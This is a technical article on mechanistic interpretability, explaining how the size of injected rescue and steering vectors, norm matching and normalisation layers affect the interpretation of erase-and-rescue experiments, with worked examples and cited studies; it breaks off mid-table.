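# Magnitude, norm matching and dose-response curves for rescue vectors in activation space

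## What does an erase-and-rescue experiment test, and why does the size of the vector matter?

An erase-and-rescue experiment tests whether a language model depends on a particular piece of information inside it. The experimenter runs the model on a question, deletes the information from the model's internal numbers, checks that the answer gets worse, and then adds a vector meant to restore it. If the right answer returns, that is some evidence that the vector carries the deleted information. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) takes the design from functional genomics, where biologists disable a gene, observe which function fails, and reintroduce the gene or a substitute to see whether the function returns.

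The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the size of the added vector, because a large enough vector can restore the answer through its size alone.

### The vector inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds one vector for every token position, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the hidden state, which many papers call an activation. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, each adds its output to what is already there:

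h_new = h_old + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running sum, so an experimenter can erase by subtracting a vector at one layer, or rescue by adding one. Every later layer then computes from the altered sum.

The norm of a hidden state h, written ‖h‖, is its length. A direction is a vector u of length 1. The inner product h·u is a signed number giving the coordinate of h along u, and (h·u)u is the projection of h onto u, the part of h that lies along u. A subspace extends this idea to several directions. Researchers often find that a distinction such as true versus false shows up along one or a few directions. Here, "content subspace" means the direction or directions where the experimenter claims the hidden state holds the content that decides the answer. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found this way may be only one of several places where the model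 represents the same thing.

At the end of the stack, a normalisation layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size (most models also have such layers before each attention and MLP part). The unembedding matrix has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of that vector with the normalised state is the token's score, or logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. The answer margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its rival. At a margin of 0 the two answers are equally probable, and at a margin of 1 the correct answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the rival.

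As a running example, suppose a hidden state has norm 100 and u is a unit content direction. The state's coordinate along u is 12.5 on prompts that the model answers with A and 7.5 on prompts that it answers with B. These figures are invented, but the description follows *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which compares a neuron's activations on pairs of true and false statements that differ in one attribute. The paper treats the average of the two activations as their shared midpoint and the difference as the contrast between them. Here the midpoint is 10, and the natural contrast, which decides between A and B, is 5, or a twentieth of the norm of the whole state.

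### Erasing a direction and putting it back

The two steps are short:

h_erased = h − (h·u)u

h_rescued = h_erased + αu

Erasure sets the coordinate along u to zero and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Rescue then writes in a new coordinate, α, which is the dose. On an A prompt, erasure removes 12.5u. A dose of 12.5 then rebuilds the original state, while a dose of 7.5 gives the state the coordinate of a B prompt. For content that spans several directions, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, used the same operation with a projection matrix P in place of the single direction, so the erased state is (I − P)h.

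Erasing a component tests whether the model needs it for an answer. If the answer survives, the model did not need that component. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models on tasks such as counting open brackets, fitted a probe (a linear classifier that reads a variable off the hidden state), and erased the probe's direction with the formula above. On the bracket task, a transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy, yet a new probe fitted to the erased states read the variable as well as the first one had. Jiang explains this with a state that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first copy leaves (0, y), which ruins any computation that takes the first copy as input but removes no information. When Jiang instead removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 0.71 and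 0.89 of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces of the same dimension. A drop after erasing one direction therefore shows that the model is sensitive to losing that direction, but the layer may still contain the information.

Rescue tests sufficiency, a word with two uses in this literature. Xu and colleagues tested sufficiency by keeping only the component Ph and discarding the rest of the state. A rescue keeps the rest and replaces only the erased part, so it tests the weaker claim that the vector αu is enough to restore the answer given everything else the model has computed about the prompt.

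If an experimenter erases the coordinate h·u from a hidden state h and adds exactly the same value back along u at the same place, the original state returns and the original answer must follow. Such a rescue tests little beyond the software. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) studied the direction that separates harmful from benign spoken requests. At every token position, they erased this direction and rescaled the erased state to its original norm. They then added the coordinate recorded at the prompt's final position to all positions. The rescued states differed from the originals, so success was not guaranteed. In one model, erasure reduced the average margin between refusing and complying from 6.85 to −0.25. Adding this single number per prompt recovered 95% of the loss, while adding a random coordinate recovered none.

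### Measuring recovery

The 95% is a value of the recovery ratio, which Foo and Lee computed prompt by prompt:

recovery = (rescued − erased) / (clean − erased)

Each term is an answer margin, and "clean" means the run without any intervention. A value of 0 means the rescue did not change the margin, and 1 means it restored the margin to its clean value.

Suppose that in the running example the margin of A over B grows by 0.4 for each unit of the coordinate and passes zero at the midpoint. An A prompt then has a clean margin of 1 and an erased margin of −4. A dose of −5 lowers the margin to −6, for a recovery of −0.4. Values below 0 mean that the added vector moved the margin even further from its clean value than erasure did. A dose of 20 raises the margin to 4, for a recovery of 1.6. Values above 1 mean that the model favours the correct answer more strongly than it did before erasure,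 which casts doubt on a claim that the vector restores something. A dose of 7.5 gives a recovery of 0.6, but the model still answers B. An experimenter needs to report both the recovery and the answer, because the margin can recover substantially while the answer stays wrong.

Barez and colleagues point out that such ratios can exceed 1, fall below 0, or become extreme when the denominator is close to zero, and they mention a newer variant bounded between 0 and 1. The bounded version would hide overshoot, which is one of the few visible signs that a vector is too large. The measure Peng and colleagues used has a similar problem. Their model has four parallel residual streams. They zeroed two at a time, restored one from its saved values, and scored recovery as the fractional reduction in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance between the model's clean and altered output probabilities. Restoring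 stream 0 while stream 1 stayed at zero recovered 84.40% on average, and the reverse recovered 58.69%. Because the divergence is never negative, the score cannot exceed 100%, and overshooting lowers it just as falling short does.

The sign of the denominator also affects what the ratio means. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), which studies how irrelevant context degrades a model's answers, uses the same ratio for restored components and reports the baseline change beside it. Where the context had raised the correct answer's score, a positive ratio means that restoration lowered it. The same problem arises in the running example on a B prompt, where the correct answer is B. Erasure moves the coordinate from 7.5 to 0, which takes the state further from A and raises the margin of B from 1 to 4. A "full recovery" would then lower the margin back to 1.

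Even a sound ratio based on the refusal margin reflects only the tokens used to compute that margin. Foo and Lee's erasure shifted the margin by similar amounts in four models, but it turned 75% of one model's refusals into harmful answers and none of another's.

### What the GPT-2 negation study restored

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) applied the ablate-and-restore logic to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention part. They wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences for GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model. They defined a Negation Effect Score as the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative wording minus its log-probability after the negated one, and counted a negative score as correct sensitivity to negation and a positive score as failure. Before any intervention, the average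 score was positive on seven of their eight sentence templates, so the model had limited sensitivity for ablation to remove.

They ranked the heads by influence on 938 pairs about abilities ("can jump", "cannot jump") and tested the top ones on 402 other pairs. The most influential heads were in layers four to six. For erasure, they ran the negated sentence and set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token before the target. For rescue, they replaced the zeros with the same heads' outputs from the affirmative sentence. Erasure raised the score, which by their definition means weaker sensitivity. Rescue raised it further above the baseline, so recovery, as measured by the ratio above, was negative.

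The paper introduces the rescue as a sufficiency test that should return the score towards its baseline. When discussing the outcome, it says the rescue tests whether the heads are "sufficient to reintroduce affirmative bias" and was not meant to restore the original behaviour. The choice of donor explains the difference. In the running example, it corresponds to erasing the 7.5 of a B prompt and writing in the 12.5 of an A prompt. The answer should move towards A, and if it does, that shows the component can push the output. This donor cannot show whether the component supplied the content that the model lost. As expected, erasing random heads had little effect, and putting each head's own saved output back changed nothing.

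On xNot360, an external set of 360 sentence pairs, the average score fell from 0.762 to 0.755 under erasure and rose to 0.764 after rescue. The rescue reversed about 1.3 times the drop, but the drop was only 0.007, so rounding in the third decimal alone could put the ratio anywhere from roughly 1.1 to 1.5. The authors describe this as performance restored above baseline. By their definition, however, a lower score is better, so erasure had slightly improved the model's handling of negation and the rescue undid the improvement. They take both the rise on their own sentences and the return on xNot360 as support for the causal role of the heads. The flat random-head control supports the claim that these heads matter. But the rescue is a weak test of sufficiency if it counts as a success whichever way it moves the score relative to baseline. The remedy is to specify beforehand what the donor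 vector should do.

### The experimenter chooses α

Al Mofael and colleagues copied whole head outputs at their original size, so they did not have to choose a dose. In a rescue along a single direction, the experimenter must choose the dose α, and the outcome depends mostly on that choice.

Take the A prompt with its erased margin of −4, and let the experimenter add some other direction w, unrelated to the content, which happens to raise the margin by only 0.04 per unit. At the size of the natural contrast, 5, it shifts the margin by 0.2 and nobody would notice it. If the effect stays proportional, any α above 100 nonetheless returns answer A, and α = 125 gives a recovery of exactly 1. That vector is longer than the entire hidden state and 25 times the natural contrast. Nearly any direction with some effect of the right sign would pass on these terms, whatever the model was computing. (How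 oversized vectors force an output in a real network, where effects do not stay proportional, is a subject of its own.)

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examines steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour. In the paper's two test cases, the vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median change in the hidden state between a prompt that demonstrates the task and a scrambled prompt that does not. When scaled down to the length of that median change, the vectors had very little effect.

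Even when a vector has a realistic length, its success may not come from its content. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes an experiment that transplants a hidden state from one run into another. A control keeps the norm of the transplanted state but turns its direction step by step towards a random one. The success rate fell at each step, but it was still 20.7% when the direction was completely random.

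Foo and Lee did not have to choose α because they could use each prompt's own coordinate. A vector built from class averages or from a probe does not come with a coordinate for the given prompt, so the experimenter has to set its length by some rule. That rule cannot be to make the vector large enough to bring the answer back, because the experiment is testing whether the answer comes back.

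## How can an oversized vector produce the right answer without carrying its meaning?

Most language models rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before converting it to logits, keeping its direction but discarding its length. Adding a vector much longer than the state therefore sets that direction almost entirely, so the logits depend on the vector and hardly at all on the prompt. If the vector happens to favour the correct answer's token, the model outputs the correct answer again, regardless of what it had computed about the question.

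### The limit at the last layer

The usual rescaling is RMS normalisation (for "root mean square"). For a state x with d coordinates,

RMSNorm(x) = √d · g ⊙ x / ‖x‖

where g is a list of scale factors fixed in training and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Multiplying x by any positive number leaves the result unchanged.

Suppose the experimenter injects αu after the last layer, so that only this normalisation and the unembedding follow. Let r be the norm of the erased state. Erasure left that state at right angles to u, so the new state has norm √(r² + α²), and

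RMSNorm(h_erased + αu) = √d · g ⊙ (h_erased + αu) / √(r² + α²)

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives the general formula for a state that still has a component along u. This formula has an extra term, 2α(h·u), under the square root.

As α grows, h_erased stays the same while the denominator grows roughly in proportion to α. The part that comes from h_erased shrinks toward zero, and the rest approaches √d · g ⊙ u. The logits therefore approach fixed values that depend on u, g and the unembedding matrix but not on the prompt. A large negative dose moves them toward the same values with the signs reversed.

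The answer margin has an equally simple form:

m(α) = (r · m_erased + α · m_u) / √(r² + α²)

Here m_erased is the margin after erasure, and m_u is the margin when the vector alone passes through the normalisation and the unembedding. The denominator is always positive, so the margin changes sign when the numerator does, at α = −r · m_erased / m_u. Any vector with a positive m_u will flip a wrong answer at some dose. Since −u gives the opposite margin to u, almost any direction can flip the answer if the experimenter may choose its sign.

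In the running example the original state has norm 100 and erasure removes a coordinate of 12.5, so r is 99.2. The previous section introduced an unrelated direction w that raises the margin by only 0.04 per unit. Near zero dose the formula has slope m_w / r, which makes m_w about 4. Assume that w, like u, is at right angles to the erased state, which is nearly true of any random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The formula then gives these values:

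| Dose α | Norm of new state | Cosine of new state with injected vector | Erased state's component after normalisation (1 = no injection) | Margin with w | Recovery with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3 | 0.05 | 0.999 | −3.8 | 0.04 |
| 12.5 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.99 | −3.5 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 141 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 316 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 1.30 |
| limit | – | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.59 |

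At the two natural doses, 5 and 12.5, what the model computed about the prompt keeps nearly all of its normal strength. That strength falls to 70% at a dose of 100 and to less than a third at 300. Under the proportional estimate in the previous section, w reached full recovery at a dose of 125. With normalisation, w reaches 0.92 at that dose and needs about 144 for full recovery, but the answer flips at 100 with or without normalisation.

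### Injection at an earlier layer

Most experiments inject in the middle of the network, where many layers still have to run. The running sum carries the vector to the end, and the final state is

h_final = h_erased + αu + R(α)

where R(α) stands for everything that the later layers add. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that the logits tend to the same limit as before, the readout of the vector alone. The reason is that R(α) stays bounded. Each attention part and each MLP normalises its input first, so it receives a vector of standard size whether the dose is 10 or 10,000, and its output cannot grow with the dose indefinitely. Divided by an ever larger norm, R(α) vanishes along with h_erased.

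Their proposition covers a vector added at every token position. For a single next-token prediction, the result also holds if the vector is added only at the position where the model makes the prediction. A vector added only at earlier positions reaches the prediction through attention, whose output is bounded, so it never dominates the final state in this way.

Kazei disagrees about earlier layers and argues that the limit argument applies only when the injected state feeds the final normalisation directly. The two positions are compatible if the limit is distinguished from what happens at finite doses. At the last layer, the margin formula is exact at every dose, and once the vector's own top token has won, no larger dose can displace it. At an earlier layer, the limit is the same but the formula is only approximate, because R(α) depends on how the later layers respond to a state unlike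 any that occurred in training. Kazei's experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, shows a dip that the last-layer formula does not produce. At layer 19 of 26, pushes of about 6, 12 and 25 times the state's norm made the model open its answer with a typical refusal word in 100%, 70% and 83% of cases.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models. They built each vector by subtracting the average hidden state on text that does not express a concept from the average on text that does, then added multiples of it, usually at a middle layer. When they added 200 times the vector, the most probable next tokens included "despair" and "sadness" for depression, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. They also measured cross-entropy, which is higher when the model predicts real text less well, on a million tokens from the web. It rose as the dose moved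 away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large doses, as expected once the output no longer depends on the input. For some layers and concepts, however, a range of doses made a dash or a full stop the most probable token, and the text degenerated.

### How the vector gets past the rest of the network

The most direct way for a vector to force an answer is to raise the answer token's logit without any help from later layers. Each layer adds to the running sum, so αu reaches the unembedding even if no later layer uses it, and it can then raise the logit if it has a favourable inner product with the answer's unembedding vector. If a vector instead represents "the country is France", later layers should turn it into "Paris" when the question asks for the capital and "French" when it asks for the language. A vector that works by the direct path raises the same token's logit for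 both questions.

A large vector also weakens everything else in the state. For example, a vector z that has no effect on either answer token has an m_z of 0. Injected at the last layer at a dose of 300, it still moves the margin in the running example from −4 to −1.3, a recovery of 0.55, because it shrinks the evidence for the wrong answer to 31% of its strength. As the dose grows, the margin approaches 0 and the recovery approaches 0.8, although the right answer never becomes more likely than the wrong one. This artefact is largest when erasure leaves the margin far below zero. In Foo and Lee's audio model, where erasure left the margin only just below zero, shrinking it to zero would account for less than 4% of the loss.

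When the injection comes earlier, the same shrinkage affects what the later layers compute. An attention head weights positions by comparing their normalised states. If every position carries the same vector at three times the norm of its own state, the prompt-derived differences between positions enter that comparison at about a third of their usual strength. The MLPs also receive an input that is mostly u.

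Later layers can counteract a small push by writing in the opposite direction, but only up to a limit. Suppose, for illustration, that in the running example they can together write at most 50 units against u. They could cancel a dose of 12.5 completely, but only a sixth of a dose of 300. How much they can write varies with depth. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that the norm of the hidden state grows exponentially from layer to layer in all the models it tested, as layer outputs accumulate in the running sum. A vector injected early therefore easily dominates the state at that layer, but later layers make much larger writes. For the same reason, a fixed strength can be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes, so a dose needs to be compared with the norm of the state it is added to.

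Scaling the whole state back to its original norm after the injection does not remove the problem, because the next normalisation discards the length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that steering behaved very similarly with and without this rescaling.

### A refusal forced at the last layer

Kazei's main experiment is an almost pure example of forcing. It used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and 784 factual questions. When the model lacks the answer, it either confabulates, giving a confident wrong answer, or refuses, usually with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei trained a linear probe to distinguish the hidden states that precede refusals from those that precede wrong answers, and used the probe's direction as the vector.

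Kazei injected the vector once, after the last layer, at the final token of the prompt. The states there had an average norm of about 1,640, and he expressed each dose as a ratio to that norm. The table gives the results for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and 30 that it had answered correctly. In a separate call, the model itself judged each full answer as a refusal, correct or wrong.

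| Dose (ratio to state norm) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong questions: opens with a refusal word | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong questions: full answer is a refusal | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Correct questions: opens with a refusal word | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Correct questions: full answer is correct | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

The effect on the first word saturates when the vector is about as long as the state. The saturated effect could be predicted without injecting the vector. Kazei passed the direction alone through the final normalisation and the unembedding, and the highest-scoring tokens were versions of "as", the word that opens most of the model's refusals. This direct vocabulary readout gives the fixed list of logits derived above, which the dose-response curve approaches as the vector gets longer.

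The effect on the whole answer is much weaker. Even when every answer opened with a refusal word, only 30% of the wrong questions ended in a refusal. In most other cases the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then named the wrong person. Kazei then left the hidden state alone and forced only the first word. Forcing "As" produced refusals on 37% of the same questions, and forcing "No" on 27%. Kazei describes this as consistent with the first token carrying the whole effect, but cautions that 30 questions are too few to establish equivalence. The design guarantees that the first token carries the whole effect, because no attention part comes after the injection point. Later tokens cannot draw on the altered state, so the vector can influence the text only through the token it selects. The experiment shows that the direction can select a refusal word, but it cannot show that the direction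 gives the model a reason to refuse.

Comparing different vectors supports the same conclusion. On 201 other wrong questions, Kazei compared the probe direction with two alternatives. One was a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that decomposes hidden states into a large dictionary of directions. The other was a vector optimised to make refusal words as probable as possible through the final normalisation and the unembedding. At 0.3 times the state's norm, the probe direction produced a refusal word on 35% of the questions, the feature on 91% and the optimised vector on 100%. The probe direction needed 0.9 times the norm to reach 92%. The most potent vector was therefore the one built only to make refusal words more probable, while the probe direction, built to distinguish the model's internal states, was the least potent.

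Another probe, fitted to the states before the final normalisation, distinguished refusals from wrong answers about as well as the original probe (88.9% against 89.4% accuracy). But at a ratio of 0.9, its direction flipped the first word on only 41% of the questions, compared with 92% for the original probe's. A direction's accuracy in distinguishing two kinds of state is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it forces a token.

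When the added vector was smaller than the state's own norm, its size alone did not explain the effect. Kazei tested three random directions of equal length and a probe trained on shuffled labels. At ratios of 0.3 and 0.9, none of these controls produced refusal words on more than 40% of the wrongly answered questions, or full refusals on more than 13%. The controls were less reassuring above the norm. At −1.2 times the norm, one random direction turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, as one would expect if its own arbitrary readout had begun to determine the first word.

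### When the text breaks before the answer changes

An experimenter can force the first word and still get fluent text after it only by injecting the vector once, at the very end of the network. If they inject it at a middle layer and at every generated token, the dose that changes the answer can also make the text incoherent.

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, tested ordinary steering as a baseline for another method. The prompt asked for a haiku on one topic, and Ou added a vector for a different topic throughout generation. The vector was the average hidden state for that topic minus the average over eight topics. Across eight pairs of topics, two layers and two strengths, the output collapsed into repetition in 26 of the 32 combinations. In the other six, it stayed coherent but kept the requested topic. Ou then added the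 vector at several layers at once, for the same eight pairs and at four strengths. Again, no strength produced a coherent haiku on the injected topic. These tests cover only one way of building a vector and one kind of task, so they do not show that every steering vector fails this way.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured the damage more finely in seven models. They rotated each hidden state until it had a chosen cosine with a concept direction, and recorded perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose sharply at a cosine of 0.7 with the norm held fixed. Making the rotated state 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of the concept moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a strong push at a fixed norm leaves less room in the state for other information from the context. This is consistent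 with the geometry, since at a cosine of 0.7 the part of the state at right angles to the concept has only 71% of the full norm. The extra length does not affect the next layer's computation, because that layer normalises its input. The benefit must come from the running sum, where a longer state reduces the relative weight of what later layers add.

### Forcing and breaking in a rescue score

Neither failure is visible in every score. A forced answer looks best when the experimenter measures the margin between two answer tokens. The margin climbs past its clean value and levels off at m_u, for a recovery above 1 whenever m_u exceeds the clean margin. If m_u happens to be close to the clean margin, recovery settles near 1 and the rescue looks perfect at every large dose. (How such curves should be read is a matter for a later section.)

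The margin between two answers can also favour the right one when the model outputs neither. If a vector is large enough to dominate the output, a random direction has about an even chance of ranking A above B, but its top token will almost certainly be something else, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. An experimenter who records only the margin, or only which of the two options scores higher, would count this as a rescue. Checking that the answer is the model's most probable token excludes such cases, though a vector whose readout ranks the answer first would still pass.

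A program that scores whole answers by keyword can easily count broken text as a success. Ou's word-matching classifier labelled the repetitive loops as being about the injected topic because they kept repeating the topic's name, so Ou had to read the outputs to classify them. A language model judge can also misclassify broken text. Kazei pushed Llama 3.2 3B towards and away from refusal with doses of about 8 times the state's norm. On 12 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the judge counted 75% of the answers as refusals after the push towards refusal and 83% after the push away from it, although the model's usual refusal openings had vanished in both cases. The score rose in both directions, so it was responding to the vector's size.

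Gemma's results show how much an oversized push can add to the reported effect. A push towards refusal at 6 times the norm turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals. The opposite push, which should have reduced refusals, produced them in 40% of cases, and some of the answers began with garbled Cyrillic or French words. At 0.3 and 0.9 times the norm, the push towards refusal produced refusals in 30% and 40% of cases, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions, so an effect specific to the direction remains but is far smaller than 87%.

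Scores that compare the model's whole output distribution with the clean run are better at detecting a collapse. The Kullback–Leibler recovery that Peng and colleagues used falls when probability shifts to punctuation or repeated words, which a two-token margin does not measure, though it does not show the direction of an overshoot. A forced answer needs a different check, because the first token may be correct and the text after it fluent. The experimenter can keep the dose fixed and change the question so that the same content calls for a different word. If the vector still produces the old word, it was promoting that token rather than supplying the content.

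## What is a natural size for an injected vector?

An injected vector has a natural size if it moves the hidden state about as far along the content direction as an ordinary change of prompt does. In the running example, that distance is the natural contrast of 5. Few papers state a dose this way. Most give only a coefficient or compare the vector with some other length, and the same vector can look small in one of these units and very large in another.

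### A coefficient on its own

The simplest way to report a dose is to give α in h + αv. The added vector has length |α|·‖v‖, so α means little to a reader who does not know ‖v‖. Shih and colleagues used similar coefficients, 15 and 10, in their two test cases, but relative to the natural change in the hidden state, the first vector was about three times as long as the second.

Scaling v to length 1 makes α the length of the injected vector, but the same length has different effects at different layers because hidden states grow longer with depth. Each layer adds its output to the state, which lengthens it unless new outputs systematically oppose what is already there. If a hidden state is the sum of n layer outputs, each of length c, its length is c√n when the outputs are at right angles to each other and cn when they all point the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assumes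 right angles and proposes dividing the running sum by √n to keep its length steady. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that growth can be roughly linear early in training, when layer outputs point in much the same direction as the original embedding.

The amount of growth depends on the model. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

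*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each layer normalises its input, so what the layer computes depends far more on the state's direction than on its scale. How much an injected vector changes that direction depends on the vector's length relative to the state's. A vector of length 50, added at right angles to a state of norm 100, tilts the state by 27 degrees. If the state's norm has grown to 430, the same vector tilts it by less than 7 degrees. A coefficient that works at an early layer may therefore fail at a late one only because the late state is longer.

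### Fractions of the state's norm

An obvious correction is to measure the vector against the state that receives it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does this separately for each token:

h_new = h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The paper tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the one with the best score. That suits steering, where the aim is a strong effect in fluent text. For a rescue the grid is too coarse. In the running example its smallest step adds a vector of length 10, which is already two natural contrasts, and its largest adds 20.

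In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences in a prompt and asked the model which sentence had changed. They set the vector's length as a multiple of the median activation norm of the sentence tokens at the injection layer, measured on one clean prompt. In their main setting, the multiple was four. They wanted a trace that the model might report, so the vector didn't need to imitate an ordinary state.

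Whether to use each token's own norm or a median matters because norms vary. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this variation three quarters of the way through each of seven models, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was 7% across the last tokens of different prompts but 479% across all prompt tokens. Much of the difference comes from the first token, which can have a disproportionately large norm in Llama and Qwen models. Scaling the injected vector to a fraction of each token's norm adds a very large vector at that position. Using an average norm makes the vector too large at all the other positions, whereas the first token barely affects a median. In Gemma-2-9B the norm varied by 53% even among last tokens, so a single length based on the median is a very different fraction of the state's norm from one prompt to the next.

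The same relative strength can have different effects across layers and models, although *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* describes it as having the same meaning in all of them. That description is true only of the geometry. Rubin and colleagues injected vectors of four times the typical norm into the released OLMo 3 32B base model, which named the right sentence in 89.6% of trials when they injected at layer 0 and in 37.7% at layer 6. They also caution that scaling to residual norms does not guarantee comparable disruption across training checkpoints.

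A more basic problem for a rescue is that most of the norm may have nothing to do with the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared hidden states of Gemma 3 at the same token positions across 3,000 trials. The cosine between pairs of states was 0.997 at the 5th percentile and 1.000 at the 95th. Two states of equal length with a cosine of 0.997 differ by less than 8% of their norm, and this difference includes everything that distinguishes the two trials. An injected vector with half the norm of a hidden state is therefore several times larger than the whole difference between one question and another.

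A few very large coordinates can make the norm even more misleading. If a state has norm 100 and one coordinate has the value 95, the other coordinates together have a norm of about 31. An injected vector with 0.3 times the state's norm is then about as long as all those other coordinates combined.

### Lengths taken from differences between prompts

The change in state between matched prompts avoids this problem, because subtraction cancels whatever the prompts share. Shih and colleagues made each pair by taking a prompt that demonstrates a task and assigning its example outputs to the wrong inputs. They compared the two states at the final token and used the median length of the change as their unit.

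The difference still contains everything that changed between the two prompts, and the change along the content direction is only part of it. Suppose matched A and B prompts in the running example differ by 20 units overall and by 5 along u. A vector of length 20 along u is then as long as the natural difference, but it moves the content coordinate four times as far as a natural change would.

Another option is to average many such differences and keep the length of the result. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) did this in *Steering Awareness*, a study of whether models can learn to report injected vectors. They took the hidden state for "Tell me about" followed by a concept, subtracted the average state over 152 neutral words, and deliberately left the vector at its raw length. A coefficient of 1 therefore adds the difference between that concept and a typical neutral word. After training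 with coefficients from 0.5 to 16, Gemma 2 9B reported almost no injections below a coefficient of 1 and more than 90% of them at 2.

The raw length depends on the baseline. Subtracting the average over neutral words gives a vector of a different length from subtracting one closely related concept. The raw length also depends on how well the individual differences agree.

### Why averaging shortens a difference vector

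Let d₁, …, dₙ be the differences for n pairs of prompts, all of length ℓ, and let ρ be the average cosine between two of them. The length of their mean is

‖mean‖ = ℓ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If all the differences point the same way, ρ is 1 and the mean has length ℓ. With many pairs and an average cosine ρ of 0.25, the mean is half as long as a typical difference. If the differences are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the mean shrinks towards zero as n grows, though with 256 pairs it is still a sixteenth as long as a typical difference.

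When the differences all have the same length ℓ, ‖mean‖/ℓ also equals the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used this cosine to predict where steering works. He built mean-difference vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable on the sets where the individual differences aligned more closely with their mean.

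If the individual differences are about equally long in every set, the sets with the least reliable steering also have the shortest raw vectors. At one fixed coefficient, these sets then get a smaller dose as well as having a less consistent direction, and the smaller dose could explain part of their poor results. Scaling every vector to a common length removes that confound but introduces another, because the vectors that averaging shortened most get the largest multipliers and so move the state furthest beyond the average difference that produced them.

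### The contrast along the direction

The natural contrast is the average difference in the coordinate along u:

natural contrast = mean of h·u over A prompts − mean of h·u over B prompts

The natural contrast includes only the part of the difference between prompts that the injection is supposed to supply, which is the average difference along the injected direction u. If u is the direction of the mean difference, the natural contrast on those same prompts equals the length of the mean difference, because the parts on which individual differences disagree cancel out in the average. In the running example, individual differences have length 20 and an average cosine of 0.25 to their mean, so the mean has length 5. Adding a raw mean difference with a coefficient of 1 therefore moves the state by one natural contrast.

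This equality holds only on the prompts that produced the vector, where chance agreement inflates the length. With 16 unrelated pairs, the mean difference is still a quarter as long as the individual differences. On new prompts, the contrast along such a spurious direction averages about zero, so the experimenter should measure the contrast on prompts that were not used to build u. A probe direction or an optimised vector has no meaningful length of its own, so its natural size can come only from projecting new states onto u.

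For content that spans several directions, Shih and colleagues provide a version of the same rule. In a separate experiment they fine-tuned models to track a changing state and then replaced one value of the state with another. The edit added

P(μ_new − μ_old)

where μ_new and μ_old are the average hidden states for the two values and P projects onto a 16-dimensional content subspace. The edit is thus exactly as large as the average difference between the two values inside that subspace.

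They also steered the same task with a function vector built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. Its update was 2.19 times as long as the edit, but only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay inside the content subspace. By these figures, its component within the subspace was only about half to four fifths as long as the edit's, which a comparison of total lengths would not show.

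The average can also hide variation between prompts. If the contrast is −5 on some pairs and 15 on others, few pairs are close to the average of 5, so a paper should report the spread as well as the average. The choice of pairs also matters, because prompts that differ in topic as well as in answer can make the contrast look larger than the answer alone would. The contrast can set the length only of a vector along the content direction. A and B prompts barely differ along a random direction, so a random control has to match the length of the vector being tested. A later section covers how such controls perform.

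### "Norm-matched" to what?

Papers often describe a vector as norm-matched without saying which reference they used, and the reference can change the dose by an order of magnitude. These are the candidates in the running example:

| Reference for the injected vector | Length | Number of natural contrasts |
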